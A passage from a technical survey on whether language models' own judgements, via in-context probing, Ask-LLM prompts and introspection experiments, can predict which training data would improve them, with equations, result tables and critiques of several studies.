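where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on z′ falls by about η times the inner product. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for the test example and (1, 3) for the training example. The inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the test loss by about 0.05. A training example with the gradient (−1, 1) has an inner product of −1 and would raise the test loss by about 0.01.

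One can also take the step and measure what happens, as *MATES* did. If x′ is the test question and y′ its correct answer, the one-step influence is

$$\mathrm{Infl}_{Loc}(z,z')=\log p(y'\mid x';\hat\theta)-\log p(y'\mid x';\theta).$$

Probing leaves the parameters alone and puts z in the prompt. The score is the share of M test examples whose correct answer becomes more probable:

$$\mathrm{ICP}(z)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\log p(y'_j\mid z,x'_j;\theta)>\log p(y'_j\mid x'_j;\theta)\big].$$

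An example that helps with 83 of 100 test questions scores 0.83, however large or small each improvement is.

Probing requires no gradients. Scoring Alpaca with Pythia-1B took Jiao and colleagues 10 GPU-hours, compared with 90 for the inner products. Probing still requires many runs of the model. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) gives a count of about 52 million for Li and colleagues' procedure, and *Data Whisperer* (2025) describes a method that puts several examples in each prompt to improve efficiency.

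### Why reading an example might resemble training on it

The argument concerns attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each earlier token i supplies two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the current token supplies a query q. In a simplified version called linear attention, the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query:

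$$\sum_i v_i(k_i^{T}q)=\Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^{T}\Big)q.$$

If the prompt contains a training example z followed by a test question z′, the sum splits into two parts:

$$(W_{z'}+\Delta W_z)\,q.$$

The first matrix comes from the test question and the second from the example. Putting the example in the prompt therefore has the same effect on this layer as leaving it out and adding ΔW to a weight matrix. A training step on a linear layer also adds a matrix built from products of this kind. Jiao and colleagues hypothesise that the resemblance extends to the whole model, so that putting z in the prompt changes the probability of the right answer in proportion to the change from a real training step on z. If so, probing scores should rank examples much as influence does.

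This is a large extrapolation. Real models apply a softmax to the matches between keys and queries, which linear attention omits, and they have other layers between the attention layers, which the theory hardly covers. We can also infer little about the update's content from its form, because the values in ΔW come from the model's existing weights and the algebra doesn't require them to equal the errors that training would correct.

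Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed the assumption of linear attention. They proved that a context C has the same effect on the output for a token x as a change to the weight matrix W that follows the attention layer:

$$\Delta W_x=\frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}},$$

where A is the attention layer's output with or without the context. But this change depends on x, whereas a training step makes one change that applies to every input. Dherin and colleagues also point out that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. They obtained an exact match with a useful training step only for a linear model with specially chosen weights. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the implied changes and real fine-tuning did reduce the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar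 directions.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a rival account, in which the model infers from the prompt what kind of process produced the text. If so, an example might help mostly by showing what sort of task comes next. Probing would then give high scores to examples that resemble the test, whether or not training on them would teach the model anything.

### Where the two rankings agree

Jiao and colleagues tested the connection with Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The test examples were always Alpaca instructions. The training candidates were other Alpaca instructions, plain questions with answers, questions about a supplied document, or 256-token stretches of pre-training text. The table gives Spearman correlations, with Pythia first and Llama second.

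| Training text | Probing and inner product | Probing and one step | One step and inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a document | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Pre-training text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

Probing agrees well with influence when both the training and the test examples are instructions, but hardly at all for other kinds of text. The last column shows that the inner product is still a fair guide to a real training step on every kind of text, so the approximation that fails is the assumption that reading an example resembles training on it.

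Even the success with instructions doesn't quite fit the theory. If probing agreed with the inner product only because both approximate a training step, their correlation should be roughly the product of their separate correlations with the step's measured effect, which is 0.48 for Pythia and 0.21 for Llama. The measured values are much higher. Both scores may rise with some feature of the examples that has little to do with the effect of a step, or the one-step measurements may be noisy.

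When training and test examples came from the same type of task, the agreement between probing and influence also fell as the examples grew further apart in meaning. Closer meanings didn't restore the agreement when the tasks differed.

Jiao and colleagues then repeated the comparison where they could control both kinds of similarity exactly. They used a transformer with 9.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained on linear regression. Each prompt contained pairs of an input x and an output

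$$y=w^{T}x,$$

followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. The hidden weights w define the task, and the inputs are the content. Probing and influence agreed when the examples and the test had the same w, unless the inputs were very dissimilar, and agreed poorly when w differed. Unlike with text, similar inputs could partly make up for a different task. The agreement also broke down as the number of examples in the prompt grew, possibly because the effect of a group differs from the effects of its members.

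Influence is itself a rough measure. The version with only an inner product leaves out the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. *Under the Influence* tested three versions by removing sentences with a particular grammatical construction or fact from the training text and retraining the model. It then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores for test items that the model got right only when it had trained on them. The version without the Hessian was consistently the weakest. Even the best version did poorly on facts: at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences stated the fact in question, where a sentence counted as stating the fact if it contained both of the fact's names.

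Inner products can nevertheless work on ordinary pre-training text. In *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, Yang, Huang and Liu (2025) computed them at 100 points in the training of a 125-million-parameter model and found an average correlation of 0.90 with a much slower estimate of each example's contribution within a batch of 16. This makes it more likely that the near-zero correlations for pre-training text are a failure of probing. The scores may still not be useful for filtering. When Yang and colleagues used a refined version of them to discard harmful examples, perplexity fell only from 8.086690 to 8.086686.

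### Training on what probing selects

The more practical test is whether probing picks examples that improve the model. Jiao and colleagues scored Alpaca with Pythia-1B, using 100 varied instructions as the test set. They drew 700 examples from each range of probing scores and fine-tuned Pythia-1B on them. For comparison, they formed ranges of the same size from the inner-product ranking. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 805 instructions with those of the original Pythia-1B.

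| Probing score | Win rate, probing | Win rate, inner product |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Above 0.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Above 0.85 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

The two methods did about equally well, but neither ranking is reliable at the top. With 805 comparisons, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.8 points, so the 10.5-point drop between the last two rows for probing is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained on the highest-scoring examples was worse than the one trained on the lowest-scoring examples. The number of examples can't explain this, because every model was trained on 700. The top examples may have been too similar to each other, which a method that scores each example separately would not detect.

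Probing also gives different results depending on its direction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, put test examples in the prompt and measured how much more probable the candidate's response became. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent, Bayes' rule would make the two directions equivalent:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{test}\mid\text{candidate})}{p(\text{test})}=\log\frac{p(\text{candidate}\mid\text{test})}{p(\text{candidate})}.$$

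Weighting examples by the reversed score beat weighting them by the usual score in 23 of 24 comparisons across datasets, training methods and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with win rates of up to 67 per cent. Part of the advantage may come from a difference in set-up, since Zhang and colleagues gave each candidate the three test examples most similar to it. But a probing score evidently depends on the probing method, so it doesn't directly measure what the model knows.

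### Why probing doesn't vouch for Ask-LLM

In-context probing supports the claim that a model's behaviour can predict which examples improve it, at least for instructions, but not the claim that a judge's stated verdict can. The researchers run the model with and without the example and calculate the difference themselves, so the model is never given both results. An Ask-LLM judge is given only the document and the rubric. A model could therefore score perfectly under probing and still answer the Ask-LLM question at random.

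Probing also works least well on the kind of text Ask-LLM was built to filter. The correlations of 0.07 and 0.12 were measured using pre-training text and instruction tests, and probing might do better if the tests were ordinary text too. But Sachdeva and colleagues evaluated the models they trained mainly on tasks such as question answering, so Ask-LLM faces the same mismatch between plain documents and structured tests.

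In these fine-tuning experiments, the same model scored the examples and learned from them, as a test of self-knowledge requires, but there was no second model for comparison. Even if Pythia's probing scores predicted the effects on Pythia better than Llama's did, that would show only that Pythia's behaviour carries information about itself. To test whether the models can also report such information, one could ask both of them the Ask-LLM question about the same Alpaca examples and correlate their answers with the probing scores and one-step effects.

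### In-context Shapley values

Scoring examples separately ignores redundancy. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, accounts for it by averaging how much an example adds across all the orders in which a group of examples could be added. Suppose two explanations of canal locks are nearly identical, and either one alone raises the log-probability of a correct answer by 4, while both together raise it by 5. Probing them separately gives each a score of 4. Each has a Shapley value of 2.5, because it adds 4 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second.

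Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tested whether single-example probing ranks examples as the full Shapley calculation would. For each of 200 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, they found the 15 records with the most similar prompts. They measured how much each record, alone in the prompt, changed the response's log-probability. They compared this ranking with one based on Shapley values, which they estimated by progressively adding the same records to the prompt in 20 random orders. The two rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.66, and single-example probing used a nineteenth of the compute.

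Song and colleagues call this close to the 0.73 agreement between two halves of the reference, each based on ten orders. That comparison is too generous because the full reference averages all 20 orders, which removes some of the noise. By the usual correction, a perfect score should correlate with the full reference at about 0.92. More importantly, the reference also comes from prompts, so the result shows that probing with one example approximates probing with many, not that either predicts the effect of training.

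Other experiments in the paper come closer to training. Song and colleagues searched for wrong labels in 160,800 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. They flagged pairs whose labels became unusually more or less probable when similar pairs appeared in the prompt, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check them. Gemini judged 32.4 per cent of the flagged pairs faulty, compared with 14.9 per cent of random ones. The score for the reverse effect, which measures how a pair affects similar pairs and is closest to what Li and colleagues used, did no better than random selection here. Deleting the flagged pairs without Gemini's check raised a trained model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.45 to 68.79 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 8,535, based on one training run for each version of the data.

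Gemini's verdicts added information that probing had missed. Among the records Gemini confirmed as errors, 56.7 per cent had gradients early in training that opposed the direction in which the model later moved, compared with 44.9 per cent of the flagged records Gemini cleared and 37.0 per cent of clean records. So a judge's answer can predict something about training, at least when the question is whether a label breaks stated guidelines. That question is easier than how much a model will learn from a web page, because a label that contradicts most of the others is bound to produce a gradient that opposes theirs.

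Song and colleagues also swapped the scoring model, which allows a small test of self-knowledge. They used Qwen3.5-9B and then Gemma3-12B to flag suspect labels in the test data, and had Gemini check the results. Gemma disagreed with the human label on 73 per cent of the errors found with Qwen's scores, but on only 64 per cent of those found with its own. Two Qwen models also disagreed more often with the labels found through Qwen's scores. If the scores reflected something specific to each model, Gemma's should have been better than Qwen's at finding labels that Gemma disagreed with. The result fits the simpler explanation that Qwen was the better scorer for every model, though the gap is small enough to be chance and the test concerned wrong labels, not training value.

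## Experiments on whether models can report facts about themselves

Unlike in-context probing, some experiments ask a model directly about itself, usually about simpler facts than training value, such as how its next answer would begin. These experiments test for privileged access, which is information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't easily get. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats privileged access as a hypothesis and cites evidence on both sides. The experiments are relevant to Ask-LLM because they show which controls are needed to support a claim of self-knowledge.

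### The cross-prediction test

Most later work builds on a test from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. The researchers fine-tune one model, A, to answer questions about its own behaviour, using records of what it did, and fine-tune a second model, B, on the same records. Then they ask both models how A would behave in new situations. If A relies only on the records, it should have no consistent advantage over B. The researchers also repeat the test with the models' roles swapped, so that a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

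The questions were about how a model would respond to a hypothetical prompt. For example, a model might be given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to give the second character of the answer it would produce if asked for the next country. If it would answer "Togo", the correct reply is "o". Other questions were about whether a number it produced would be even, or whether it would choose the more profitable of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Each model was trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and then tested on questions from six others.

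Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. After it, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. In a separate experiment, more examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

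In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour that GPT-4o had learned to predict. They fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also altered its answers to other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The new training included no questions about the model's own behaviour, so the earlier training examples, which recorded its old behaviour, can't explain why its predictions matched the new behaviour more often.

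The ability was narrow. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or tell whether an opinion had biased their answers. Training on self-prediction also didn't consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself. Before replying, it works out the answer it would have given and then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain the failures, since a model can work out its next word in one forward pass but not a whole story.

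### The advantage of being similar

GPT-4o might predict Llama badly just because the two models are very different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with very similar ones. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

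For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured which one a model gave the higher probability. They also asked the model directly, for example which was the better English sentence. They then correlated model A's stated preferences with model B's probabilities, for every pair of models and for each model with itself. In essence, they fitted

$$r(\text{stated}_A,\text{measured}_B)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B)+\beta_2\,[A=B],$$

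where the last term applies only if A and B are the same model. Privileged access would make β₂ positive. Similarity mattered, but being the same model gave no further advantage. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense text that had no correct answer. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

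This experiment is the closest one here to Ask-LLM, because a model gives a prompted verdict on a text and the researchers compare it with a measured fact about how that model processes the text. If models can't report the probability they assign to a sentence, an Ask-LLM judge's "yes" probably doesn't reflect how familiar the document is to that particular judge. However, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that the conclusion rests on null results. The models may have an ability that these prompts didn't bring out, and Binder and colleagues' models had needed fine-tuning.

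Similarity also explains much of a more positive result. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that appears for a certain kind of input, such as city names. The table shows how well each model's descriptions matched reference descriptions and how well they predicted when other activation patterns would occur.

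| Model that gives the description | Match with reference | Prediction of other activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B did better than a much larger model and an unrelated one, which Li, Guo and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the two models most closely related to it did about as well, probably because they represent information in nearly the same way, whereas the other models have to learn to translate its representations into their own. Without a preliminary step that aligned the 70-billion-parameter model's activations with the target's, the larger model's first score was only 63.9. If training value worked like this, a developer could ask a model closely related to the learner and get an equally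 good answer.

The cross-prediction test hasn't always given the same result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other model did itself. Both models are small, so this doesn't overturn the result for Llama 70B and GPT-4o, but it shows that models don't always have an advantage in predicting their own behavior.

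Two other studies found an advantage without training the models to predict themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks, including predicting a later word of an answer and predicting the choice a model would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families that gave the same answers, even stronger ones. Neither study used near-twins for comparison, so similarity could account for both results.

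### Equally cheap outside methods

A self-report is also of little use if someone else could get the same information just as easily. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a permissive definition, under which a report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and infers from it whether its temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) is high or low.

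Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and announces that they have a fever, which anyone reading the thermometer could have done. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

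This standard is demanding for data selection. An outsider can measure the learner's perplexity on the document, or apply a classifier trained on earlier training results, with no more compute than an Ask-LLM score takes. A model's opinion of what would improve it has to beat both those methods and another model's opinion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple linear classifier did as well as a model, or better, on a task that seems to require the model to access its own activations. The task comes from an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted short descriptions of actions into two groups according to the model's activations. The model sees some descriptions with their group labels and then has to assign new ones to the right group. Singh and colleagues trained their classifier, called a probe, on the input embeddings, which represent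 the words before the model has processed them in context.

The model could therefore have succeeded by learning from the examples what kind of sentence belonged in each group. When Singh and colleagues instead based the groups on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group. They found the same weakness in an experiment on whether a remembered fact or a false statement in the prompt influenced a model more. Models had to place the strength of each influence in one of three classes. They were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, while probes given only the embeddings of two names were right 48 to 57 per cent.

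Similarly, the small classifiers trained on a large model's ratings for FineWeb-Edu reproduce those ratings to a large extent using only document embeddings from a different model. The part they reproduce can't depend on the large model's privileged access to itself.

Singh and colleagues add the stricter condition that a model must represent something about its own states and not merely use them. In their view, the models in *Looking Inward* could have passed the cross-prediction test by running their ordinary computation, without any such representation. This is a fair objection to strong claims about introspection, but it matters less for data selection, because an accurate prediction of which text would improve a model would be useful even if it came from self-simulation.

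### Knowledge that most models share

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B could predict which exam questions each of them would answer correctly. Without seeing the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting either one's success. This may mean that neither has privileged access to what it knows. But if the two models mostly know the same things, each could predict the other's success by predicting its own, which would hide any privileged access.

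Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a way to separate the two possibilities. They trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether that model, or another, would answer a question correctly. The three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, matched in whether they were right or wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions, and on the full tests a model's own activations predicted its success little better than another model's did. The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success about 5 per cent better than the other model's did, but on mathematics they still had no advantage.

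This is good evidence that a model contains information about its own factual knowledge that other models lack, but not that the model can report that information, because the predictions came from probes that the researchers had trained on the correct results.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' reports about their own behaviour are mostly generic rather than specific to the model. They tested 12 models on nine evaluations. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with the measured behaviour at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they also saw a record of how they had behaved in other situations, but Claude Sonnet 4, predicting their behaviour from the same record, reached 0.28. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their answers about themselves matched their own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better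 than other models' behaviour (0.25). The most advanced models did not do clearly better.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they put their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of AI agents in general. If a similar bias affected judgements of training data, a question about "you" could produce scores that differ from those of the general Ask-LLM question but are no more accurate.

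Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Predicting a single answer is easier than predicting a general tendency, and the researchers suggest this is because a model computes its answer in a forward pass, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer, whereas no single forward pass contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across many situations.

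A model is even less able to determine a document's training value by simulating itself. It would have to work out how training on the document would change its parameters and how the changed model would then perform on a set of tests, and an ordinary forward pass does neither.

### Concept injection

Some of the best evidence for privileged access comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey recorded activations in Claude models while they processed requests such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting vector roughly represents the concept of bread. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added such a vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

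At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In the successful trials it announced the injection before mentioning the concept, so it hadn't inferred the injection from its own words. The vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so nobody could have told from the prompt whether there was one. The self-report experiments criticised by Singh and colleagues lacked this control.

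Researchers disagree about what the model detects. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". It seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. At many layers, Qwen also said "yes" as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At the other layers, it still gave some absurd answers, including claims to feel as though it had hands, but less often than it reported injections.

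Singh and colleagues used a prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injection. They couldn't reliably distinguish the prompt from an injection even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the possible answers. This suggests that the models are sensitive to anything unusual.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the internal change causes the report. They also set models the harder task of saying which of ten positions in a fixed text received the injection. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged between 44 and 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They found that a small group of attention heads affects whether the models report a change,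 and that one or two heads in a later layer help determine which position they report.

A vague sense that something is unusual can't explain how the models located the change. However, Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials, and one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, correctly answered "none" in only 63 per cent of trials without an injection.

Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the pattern of activations Gemma3-27B uses to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after training that contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones. A model's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, which strengthens the objection to Song,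 Mahowald and Hu's null result.

These experiments concern a model's present state. The value of training data depends on the state the model would be in after further training, so success in concept-injection experiments gives little reason to expect a model to know that value.

### What an Ask-LLM result would have to look like

To apply the cross-prediction test to data selection, researchers would first measure the training value of the same documents for two models, A and B. They could use one-step measurements like those in *MATES*. They would then fine-tune both models on some of the documents to predict the values measured for A, and test them on the rest. Finally, they would repeat the fine-tuning and testing with B as the target.

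Fine-tuning A to predict training value could also change which documents help it. Binder and colleagues handled the same problem by having both models predict A's behaviour after its self-prediction training. Researchers could likewise measure the training values again after fine-tuning and use the new values in the comparison. Without fine-tuning, they could ask each model which documents would improve A, which would improve B, and which would improve language models in general.

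Here is an invented result that would pass, with the correlation between each judge's scores and the measured training values.

| Judge | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Near-twin of A | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Near-twin of B | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Best equally cheap outside method | 0.52 | 0.52 |

If A's near-twin also reached 0.58 for A, the advantage would come from the similarity between the two models. Asking A about itself would have added nothing if A also reached 0.58 when asked about language models in general.

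The gaps in the table are small because there may be little for self-knowledge to add. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a tenth of the predictable variation in training value is peculiar to one learner, that measurement noise limits any correlation to 0.95, and that general knowledge alone gives a correlation of 0.50. Perfect knowledge of the peculiar part would then raise the correlation to

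$$\sqrt{0.50^2+0.10\times0.95^2}\approx0.58.$$

Distinguishing a correlation of 0.58 from one of 0.50 would take about 600 documents if the two came from separate samples. Using the same documents for both judges could reduce that number, but it would increase if self-knowledge were far from perfect, as it presumably is. A more efficient experiment could follow Ashuach and colleagues and concentrate on documents that help one model much more than the other.

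None of the Ask-LLM experiments described so far is like this. The judges chose text for other models, and the question in the original prompt was about language models in general, which would be the control question in a test of self-knowledge. The studies also didn't measure each document's value, so there is no measurement to compare a verdict with. Developers have little reason to run such an experiment, since a filter is equally useful whether or not the judge's knowledge is about itself.

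Factual text would be the best place to start. A document should usually teach more to a model that doesn't already know its contents, and Ashuach and colleagues found information in each model's activations about which facts that model knew. Researchers could pick some articles whose facts only model A can recall and others whose facts only model B can recall, ask each model which articles would improve it, and check the answers by training both models on the articles.

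## Models that use judgements about themselves to choose their own training data

A model that could predict which questions it would get wrong could train on those questions. In most of the data-selection experiments so far, the judge chose text for a different learner, so any knowledge it had about itself was of little use. In the experiments below, the judge and the learner are the same model or nearly the same.

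### Asking a model what it can solve

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem and asked them to choose between solving it themselves and delegating it to a more powerful model. The models had to choose before attempting a solution, and had to explain their choice.

The researchers first tried this prompt on models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, using 490 mathematics problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition questions. Every model chose to solve more problems than it answered correctly in a separate attempt, and some chose to solve nearly all 490.

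They then trained six Qwen3 and OLMo2 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to choose better. Each model made five attempts at every training problem. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. The mathematics rule is lenient, since a model that solves a problem one time in five would pass about two thirds of the time.

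Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on the correct choices, either alone or after an explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanations and choices, and training made those ending in the correct choice more likely. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Assessment is the F1 score averaged over the two choices, measured against what the model could solve after training. A model that always chose to solve would have scored about 0.43 in mathematics. Ability is the percentage of the model's original accuracy that remained.

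| Training | Assessment, maths | Ability, maths | Assessment, science | Ability, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100 | 0.42 | 100 |
| Choices alone | 0.41 | 13 | 0.31 | 21 |
| Choices with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95 | 0.60 | 87 |
| Choices with a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101 | 0.64 | 102 |

Fine-tuning on the choices alone destroyed most of the ability the model was supposed to assess. The six models kept an average of 34 per cent of their original accuracy in mathematics and 20 per cent in science. The training examples also went out of date, because they recorded what the model could do before fine-tuning. Over three passes through the science data, Qwen3-4B's choices matched these examples more and more closely but became worse at predicting what it could still solve.

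Yang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but their other experiments suggest that fine-tuning changed the models too much. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, the models kept 99 to 100 per cent of their ability. Penalising departures from the original model's outputs also helped, and Yang and colleagues used such a penalty in their reinforcement learning. Training on one-word answers may also have taught the models to skip the reasoning steps a problem needs, which would explain why training with explanations reduced their ability less.

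### Whether the assessment is specific to the model

A model could do well at this task by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To test that, the researchers gave the Qwen models and an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, 32 attempts at each of 722 programming problems. The Qwen models' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates after controlling for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's after controlling for their own.

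The choices therefore contain information about Qwen that OLMoE's results lack. But OLMoE comes from a different developer and was trained on different data, so a close relative of Qwen might have been a much better guide.

Another result from the study gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers trained separate judges for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which could solve 78.2, 81.8 and 82.0 per cent of the problems respectively. The smallest model's judge selected 78.5 per cent of the problems to be solved, and the other two judges selected about 89 per cent. The smallest model's judge was therefore closer to each larger model's true rate than that model's own judge was. These figures are only totals, and a judge can get the total right while selecting the wrong problems.

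The programming experiment also compares Qwen's judgement with OLMoE's ability, not with OLMoE's judgement of Qwen. A cross-prediction test would need a second model fine-tuned on the same records of Qwen's successes and failures. Without that test, Qwen's advantage could come entirely from the records.

### Selecting the questions a model would delegate

Yang and colleagues then used self-assessment to choose training data. They took two Qwen3 models that had learned to assess themselves on science questions and had each score 50,000 medical exam questions. The score is the probability that the model chooses to delegate, calculated like an Ask-LLM score but with only the two choices as possible answers.

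The researchers also measured the original model's loss on each correct answer. They discarded the 20 per cent of questions with the lowest loss as too easy, and the 20 per cent with the highest loss as probably faulty or far too hard. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining questions that had the highest probability of delegation. The table gives the model's accuracy on 500 other medical questions after training on 5 or 10 per cent of the pool.

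| Selection | 1.7B, 5% | 1.7B, 10% | 4B, 5% | 4B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Random, from the middle band of losses | 41 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Lowest loss | 41 | 43 | 49 | 51 |
| Self-assessment | 43 | 45 | 57 | 56 |

The larger model gained a lot. It had scored 42 per cent before fine-tuning and reached only 48 per cent when trained on the whole pool. Discarding the extremes can't explain the gain, since training on random questions from the middle band helped little. For the smaller model, self-assessment beat random selection by at most 3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points because the test had only 500 questions.

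Oddly, the second-best selection for the larger model consisted of the questions with the lowest loss. Those are the easiest questions according to the model's own probabilities, whereas self-assessment is supposed to find questions the model can't solve. Perhaps both methods favour some other useful feature, such as clearly worded answers.

Predicting failure is also different from predicting that training would help. The same study shows this in another setting, where a model with 1.7 billion parameters could pass science questions to one with 32 billion. The small model failed on 49.1 per cent of the questions, but the large one could correctly answer only some of those, equal to 29.9 per cent of all the questions. Similarly, a model may be right that it can't solve a medical question and still learn nothing from training on it. The researchers devised the rule that used the model's self-assessments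 to choose training data.

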